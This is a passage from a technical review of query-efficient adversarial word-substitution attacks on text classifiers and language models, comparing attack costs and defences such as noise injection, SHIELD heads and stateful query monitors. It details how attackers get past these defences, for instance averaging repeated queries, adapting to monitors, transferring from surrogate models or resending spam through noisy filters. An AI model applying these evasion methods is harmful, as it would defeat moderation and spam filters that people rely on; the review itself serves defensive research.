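Human judgments of altered texts also need a baseline from unaltered texts. Judges in *BufferSearch* correctly labelled 72.3% of the original MR texts and 65.2% of the altered ones, a drop of only 7.1 percentage points. LBA reports that volunteers chose the original label for 70.4% of its altered MR texts, but it gives no such baseline.

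Stricter human checks reject far more altered texts. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) had five annotators check each altered text and kept it only if at least four agreed on a label and that label matched the original. This curation discarded 86% of the altered SST-2 texts on average. In *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), a competition entry on misinformation classifiers, human judges found that only 11% of the altered texts kept their meaning, although automatic scores were much higher. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, 7% kept their meaning, 63% changed meaning, and 30% were nonsensical. This is an especially hard case because nearly all of that sample came from attacks on a model trained to resist them, and BeamAttack can delete words as well as replace them.

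Counting only valid successes, those where the text's correct label is unchanged, can reverse a comparison between attacks. Suppose attack A uses an average of 60 queries per text and succeeds on 90% of texts, but only 60% of its successes are valid. Attack B uses 70 queries per text and succeeds on 75%, and 90% of its successes are valid. A looks better on the two published measures, query count and success rate. But from 100 texts, A produces 54 valid adversarial examples at about 111 queries each, while B produces about 68 at about 104 queries each.

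### The main methods compared

In the table, "scores" means the soft-label setting and "labels" the hard-label setting. The data column leaves out synonym lists and word vectors, which all these attacks need in some form.

| Method | Feedback needed | Data needed in advance | What the published query count covers | Victim models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Scores | None | Ranking and replacement | BERT, recurrent and convolutional networks |
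| Hybrid Select | Scores | None | Ranking and replacement, successful attacks only | BERT variants, GPT-2, Llama 3 |
| Explain2Attack | Scores | Labelled texts from a similar dataset | Replacement; ranking needs no queries | BERT, recurrent and convolutional networks |
| BufferSearch | Scores | None; the table fills during attacks | Ranking and replacement | BERT, recurrent and convolutional networks |
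| Blockwise Bayesian Attack | Scores | None | Search and the final reduction of changes | BERT, XLNet, recurrent network |
| ABP, guided | Labels, but scores to build the prior | About 10,000 similar texts | Search and pruning, without building the prior | BERT, ALBERT, recurrent network, Amazon's service |
| SEP-Attack | Labels | Surrogate models for the same task | Finished texts sent to the victim model | BERT, older networks, two commercial services, Llama 3, Mistral, GPT-3.5 |
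| TDOA | Labels | 50 texts labelled by the victim model | Finished texts, without the 50 training queries | BERT, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 |
| LBA | Labels | None | All queries, including the random start | BERT, older networks, Llama 2, Vicuna, GPT-4o |

### Which generations of models the evidence covers

Most detailed query counts come from attacks on BERT, which dates from 2018, and on even older types of network. This hasn't changed much in recent papers. For example, *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) attacks BERT, a convolutional network and a recurrent one. Its genetic attack lowers accuracy further than two earlier attacks, but typically changes almost twice as many words and uses up to eight times as many queries.

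Fewer tests have been run on language models, and they mostly cover models released between 2022 and 2024. Attacking a larger model doesn't always take more queries. In *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, the query count for hyperpartisan news rose from 648 against BERT to 1,561 against Gemma 7B, a language model from Google. For rumours, it fell from 4,425 to 977.

*Confidence Elicitation* (2025) attacks language models that return no scores. It prompts the model to state its confidence and uses the answer to guide the replacements, which lets the attack detect progress before the label changes. Its success rate rose when it could change more words or choose from more synonyms, so the search space matters for language models too.

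The newest general-purpose victim models are GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3, both from 2025. There appear to be no published query counts for word-substitution attacks on the leading models of 2026. The closest evidence is *JevAdvBench* (2026), which tests Jev, a model trained to make decisions with calibrated confidence. It reports that edits to the form of a single text, the category that includes synonym swaps, "barely move" Jev. In its own attacks, the attacker writes the description of the situation that Jev judges, which allows far more freedom than replacing a few words.

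## How defences affect query-efficient attacks

Nearly all the query counts so far come from attacks on undefended models. A defence can hide the scores that guide an attack's search, make the model's answers inconsistent, detect repeated queries about the same text, or remove weak points from the model. The first three make the search harder without necessarily making the model better at classifying altered texts, so they matter most to attacks that query the victim model many times.

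### Hiding or falsifying the scores

The simplest defence is to return only the predicted label. This stops TextFooler, BufferSearch and the Blockwise Bayesian Attack, which need scores, but not hard-label attacks such as LimeAttack. Comparing LimeAttack with TextFooler suggests that hiding the scores can make an attack take roughly 16 times as many queries, but this doesn't stop an attacker who can make that many. Honest users also lose the scores, which they may need to send uncertain cases to a human moderator.

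A service can also return misleading scores. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen et al., 2022) adjusts a model's scores after the model has classified the input, so that a search guided by them tends to move in the wrong direction. An image classifier with this defence kept 80.6% accuracy under an attack with 2,500 queries, compared with 67.4% for the best earlier defence. These results may not carry over to text.

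### Adding noise inside the model

Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, leave the scores visible but make them unreliable. Their defence, AdvFooler, needs no retraining. A model such as BERT processes a text in layers, each of which turns one set of numbers into another. AdvFooler adds fresh random noise at every layer each time the model receives a query:

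z_(l+1) = h_l(z_l + ε)

Here z_l is the input to layer l, h_l is the layer's calculation, and ε is noise drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance ν.

The effect on word importance follows from a short calculation for noise added at one point. Let g be the part of the model after that point. A small noise vector v changes the output by about ∇g · v, which has variance ν‖∇g‖². A deletion score is the difference between two outputs, each with its own noise, so the variances add up:

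variance of I(w) ≈ ν × (‖∇g‖² for the full text + ‖∇g‖² for the text without w)

The noise has a mean of zero, so it doesn't change the average score. The theorem as printed omits the squares, but they follow from its proof.

In an invented example, deleting "awful" lowers the probability of the correct label by 0.10 and deleting "script" lowers it by 0.06. If the noise in each query has a standard deviation of 0.04, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.04 × √2, or about 0.057, so the attack ranks "script" above "awful" about 24% of the time. Noise also affects the replacement step, because the attack keeps the best of up to 50 noisy results, and that result may rank first by chance.

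The predicted label changes much less often, because most unaltered texts lie far from the decision boundary. The defender raises ν until accuracy on unaltered texts has fallen by an acceptable amount, which Hoang and colleagues set at 1%.

They compared AdvFooler with several other defences. FreeLB is a form of adversarial training. SAFER and RanMASK classify many copies of each text, with random synonyms or random masks, and combine the answers. TMD moves a text's internal representation closer to those of ordinary texts. The table gives BERT's accuracy before and during a TextFooler attack, the average number of queries, and the time BERT took to classify the IMDB test set.

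| Defence | AG News accuracy | AG News queries | IMDB accuracy | IMDB queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% → 36.8% | 317 | 92.1% → 11.9% | 439 | 75 s |
| FreeLB | 95.1% → 49.9% | 357 | 92.3% → 28.9% | 670 | 75 s |
| SAFER | 94.4% → 46.7% | 333 | 92.1% → 50.5% | 1,262 | 1,772 s |
| RanMASK | 90.1% → 54.6% | 512 | 92.6% → 35.8% | 2,392 | 1,752 s |
| TMD | 94.4% → 51.6% | 745 | 92.1% → 45.1% | 2,736 | 100 s |
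| AdvFooler | 93.7% → 50.1% | 701 | 91.9% → 49.1% | 2,759 | 77 s |

AdvFooler had its largest effect on IMDB, where it quadrupled accuracy under attack and increased the number of queries sixfold. Failed attacks use the most queries, so some of that increase would occur with any effective defence. But on AG News, BERT had almost the same accuracy under attack with FreeLB as with AdvFooler, and TextFooler needed only half as many queries against FreeLB. AdvFooler's noise evidently makes the search itself less efficient.

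On AG News, AdvFooler lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by about 1.5 percentage points, more than the 1% limit. The paper reports a drop of 0.53, apparently because it compares accuracy on the full test set with the undefended model's accuracy on the 1,000 attacked texts. Adding AdvFooler to a model trained with FreeLB raised accuracy under attack to 63.2% on AG News. On IMDB, accuracy under attack with the combination was 50.3%, hardly higher than with AdvFooler alone.

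### What averaging repeated queries costs

An attacker can send the same text several times and average the scores. With r repetitions, the standard deviation of the noise falls by a factor of √r. In the example with "awful" and "script", nine repetitions would reduce the chance of ranking the two words in the wrong order from 24% to about 2%. But ranking all the words of a 200-word review would then take 1,800 queries instead of 200.

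Hoang and colleagues tested an attacker who averages in this way. Their normal budget was 50 queries per word, or about 2,150 for an average AG News item. The table gives BERT's accuracy under TextBugger.

| Test set | No defence | AdvFooler | AdvFooler, averaging, same budget | AdvFooler, averaging, ten times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 35.2% | 50.1% | 72.2% | 40.5% |
| IMDB | 9.2% | 42.4% | 59.5% | 38.6% |

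With the same query budget, averaging weakened the attack because the queries ran out sooner. Ten times the budget removed about two thirds of the protection on AG News but only a ninth on IMDB. At the price and speed that Zang and colleagues measured for Microsoft's service, using all of the larger budget on one AG News item would cost about $43 and take six hours. The 352 queries that TextBugger averaged against the undefended model would cost about 70 cents.

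Other attacks may handle noise with fewer queries. The Gaussian process in the Blockwise Bayesian Attack allows for noisy measurements, and BufferSearch averages each substitution's effect over many texts. AdvFooler's tests include neither attack.

Noise also disrupts hard-label attacks because they work close to the decision boundary, where a small disturbance can change the label. The attack may stop at a text that received the wrong label only by chance. To exclude such cases, Hoang and colleagues sent each finished text to the model five times and took the most common label. Accuracy under a hard-label attack rose from 58.3% without noise to between 78.8% and 85.7%, depending on the amount of noise. But some attackers need only one wrong label. If a spam message gets past a noisy filter 20% of the time, sending it ten times gives an 89% chance that at least one copy gets through.

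### Prediction heads that change with the text

Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *SHIELD*, make answers inconsistent in a different way. They replace a model's last layer with five small classifiers, called heads, and train them to rely on different features of a text. The output combines the heads' scores y_j:

output = (1/5) × Σ α_j w_j y_j

The weight w_j depends on the text, while α_j is partly random. When an attacker changes a word, the weights change too, so a drop in the score may come from a different mix of heads and have little to do with the word's importance. Averaging repeated queries can remove only the randomness in α_j.

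The SHIELD defence raised BERT's accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 8% to 26% on film reviews, from 25% to 42% on hate speech and from 44% to 92% on clickbait headlines. Performance on unaltered texts hardly changed. Averaged over three attacks and the three datasets, accuracy under attack was 31% without a defence, 45% with adversarial training and 58% with SHIELD. Le and colleagues report results for the single model that did best on the test set, so a typical model may do worse.

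### Detecting near-identical queries

Query monitoring detects an attack by the similar queries it sends. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced the idea for image classifiers. The service stores recent queries and compares each new one with them. If a query is too similar to an earlier one, the service can reject it or block the account.

A simplified version for text could compare runs of five consecutive words. A 200-word review contains 196 such runs, and replacing one word changes at most five of them, so at least 97% stay the same. In a 20-word sentence, at least 11 of the 16 runs, or 69%, stay the same. Altered copies are therefore easiest to recognise when the text is long, and long texts usually take the most queries to attack.

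Blacklight, a monitor first built for images, turns each text into word vectors and computes a short code that is similar for similar texts. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), it reduced TextFooler's success rate against BERT from 100% to 0% on 100 texts. A preliminary attack in the same paper, adapted to the monitor, succeeded on 78% of texts and changed 20% of the words on average. TextFooler changed only about 6% of the words in IMDB reviews when Jin and colleagues attacked an undefended BERT, so the monitor may still force an attacker to make edits that are much more visible.

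A stricter monitor catches more attacks but also rejects more legitimate queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate that account for this trade-off. On images, a stricter similarity threshold raised Blacklight's false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9%. A service with a million queries a day would then wrongly flag 9,000 instead of 2,000. Text services may have more trouble with legitimate near-copies, because people resubmit edited drafts and post messages based on the same template.

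### Adversarial training

Adversarial training retrains the model with altered texts and their correct labels. Maheshwary and colleagues did this with altered versions of 10% of the training texts from IMDB and from an entailment dataset. BERT's accuracy under attack then rose by 35%, the share of words the attack had to change rose by 17%, and the attack needed more queries.

The 35% increase in accuracy is probably in percentage points. The attack had succeeded on 96.4% of IMDB reviews, leaving BERT with an accuracy of roughly 3%. A relative increase of 35% would have added only about one point. The test used the same attack for training and evaluation, which favours the defence.

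Query-efficient attacks reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. At 563 queries per review, altering 1,200 IMDB reviews, a tenth of the training set, takes about 680,000 runs of the model. PWWS would need about 1.9 million.

### Attacks that send only a few finished texts

SEP-Attack searches on surrogate models and sends the victim model at most ten finished texts, so most of these defences have little effect on it. It doesn't use the victim's scores, and noise in the victim's answers can't affect its search. A monitor has no earlier version to compare with the first text, but it might flag some of the later ones.

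Many attacks would still succeed if a monitor blocked every text after the first. Against GPT-4o on the Emotion dataset, TDOA's success rate would fall from 63.7% with five finished texts to 40.8% with one. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* treats transfer attacks as a separate problem that needs its own defence.

Noise can still help a model classify some finished adversarial texts correctly. Hoang and colleagues ran HotFlip, a white-box attack that uses gradients to choose its edits, on the noise-free BERT and gave the resulting texts to the noisy version. The noisy model's accuracy on AG News was 48.3%, compared with 37.7% for the undefended model and 60.8% when HotFlip attacked the noisy model directly. On IMDB the figures were 77.3%, 59.3% and 84.4%. Some of these texts probably lay just past the decision boundary, where a little noise can restore the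 correct label. SEP-Attack pushes its texts further past the boundary, so noise should help less against it, but the AdvFooler tests don't cover attacks built on separate surrogate models.

*SEP-Attack* reports tests on two defended versions of BERT, one adversarially trained with HotFlip and the other using SHIELD. The table gives success rates for SEP-Attack with ten queries and for the other attacks with 100 queries.

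| Attack | AG News: no defence | HotFlip training | SHIELD | IMDB: no defence | HotFlip training | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-Attack | 58.8% | 33.3% | 47.1% | 99.1% | 85.4% | 97.9% |
| Blockwise Bayesian | 40.5% | 30.0% | 39.2% | 45.4% | 45.2% | 37.8% |
| HQA-Attack | 33.0% | 29.1% | 41.6% | 27.8% | 24.3% | 24.4% |
| TextBugger | 27.6% | 29.3% | 26.4% | 13.6% | 14.5% | 4.5% |
| TextFooler | 18.8% | 16.0% | 19.8% | 7.1% | 7.6% | 4.1% |

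SEP-Attack had the highest success rate in every column, but HotFlip training also reduced its rate the most, by 25.5 percentage points on AG News and 13.7 on IMDB. Retraining probably moved BERT's weak points away from those of the surrogates, which had no such training. *SEP-Attack* does not describe adapting the attack to either defence. Repeating the test with surrogates that also had HotFlip training would show how much of the protection remains.

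The IMDB results for SHIELD fit the idea that inconsistent answers mainly disrupt searches on the victim model. TextBugger lost two thirds of its success rate and TextFooler more than two fifths, while SEP-Attack lost about one point. The AG News results don't fit this idea, because SEP-Attack lost nearly 12 points, the Blockwise Bayesian Attack barely changed, and HQA-Attack did better with the defence than without it. HQA-Attack may have done better because changing answers give a label-only attack more chances to receive a wrong label.

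SHIELD also lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered texts in these tests, from 93.0% to 88.0% on AG News and from 90.9% to 88.0% on IMDB. HotFlip training lowered accuracy by less than 1.5 points on both datasets. Le and colleagues had found that SHIELD caused almost no loss of accuracy on their own datasets.

### Checking each text on its own

A defence that handles each text separately can work no matter how many queries the attacker used to produce it. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, combine two such defences, a detector for unnatural text and a step that randomly rewords the text before the model classifies it. The rewording may swap in synonyms, insert adverbs, use a language model to fill in masked words, or translate the text into another language and back.

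Randomly rewording each adversarial example once stopped more than half of them from fooling the classifier. An attack adapted to this randomness succeeded only slightly more often than an ordinary one. But the defence may be weaker against an attacker who can send ten versions of a text, because only one of them has to survive the rewording.

A more recent detector, *RTD-Guard* (2026), looks for words that seem to have replaced others. It needs no examples of attacks and very few queries to the classifier, whereas some earlier detectors need at least one query for every word. It is meant to detect query-based word substitution attacks such as TextFooler, PWWS and BAE. SEP-Attack's texts might be easier to detect, since it changes up to 15% of the words and has weak checks on meaning. There appear to be no published tests of defences from 2025 or 2026 against SEP-Attack, TDOA or ABP, whether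 or not the attacks are adapted to the defence.
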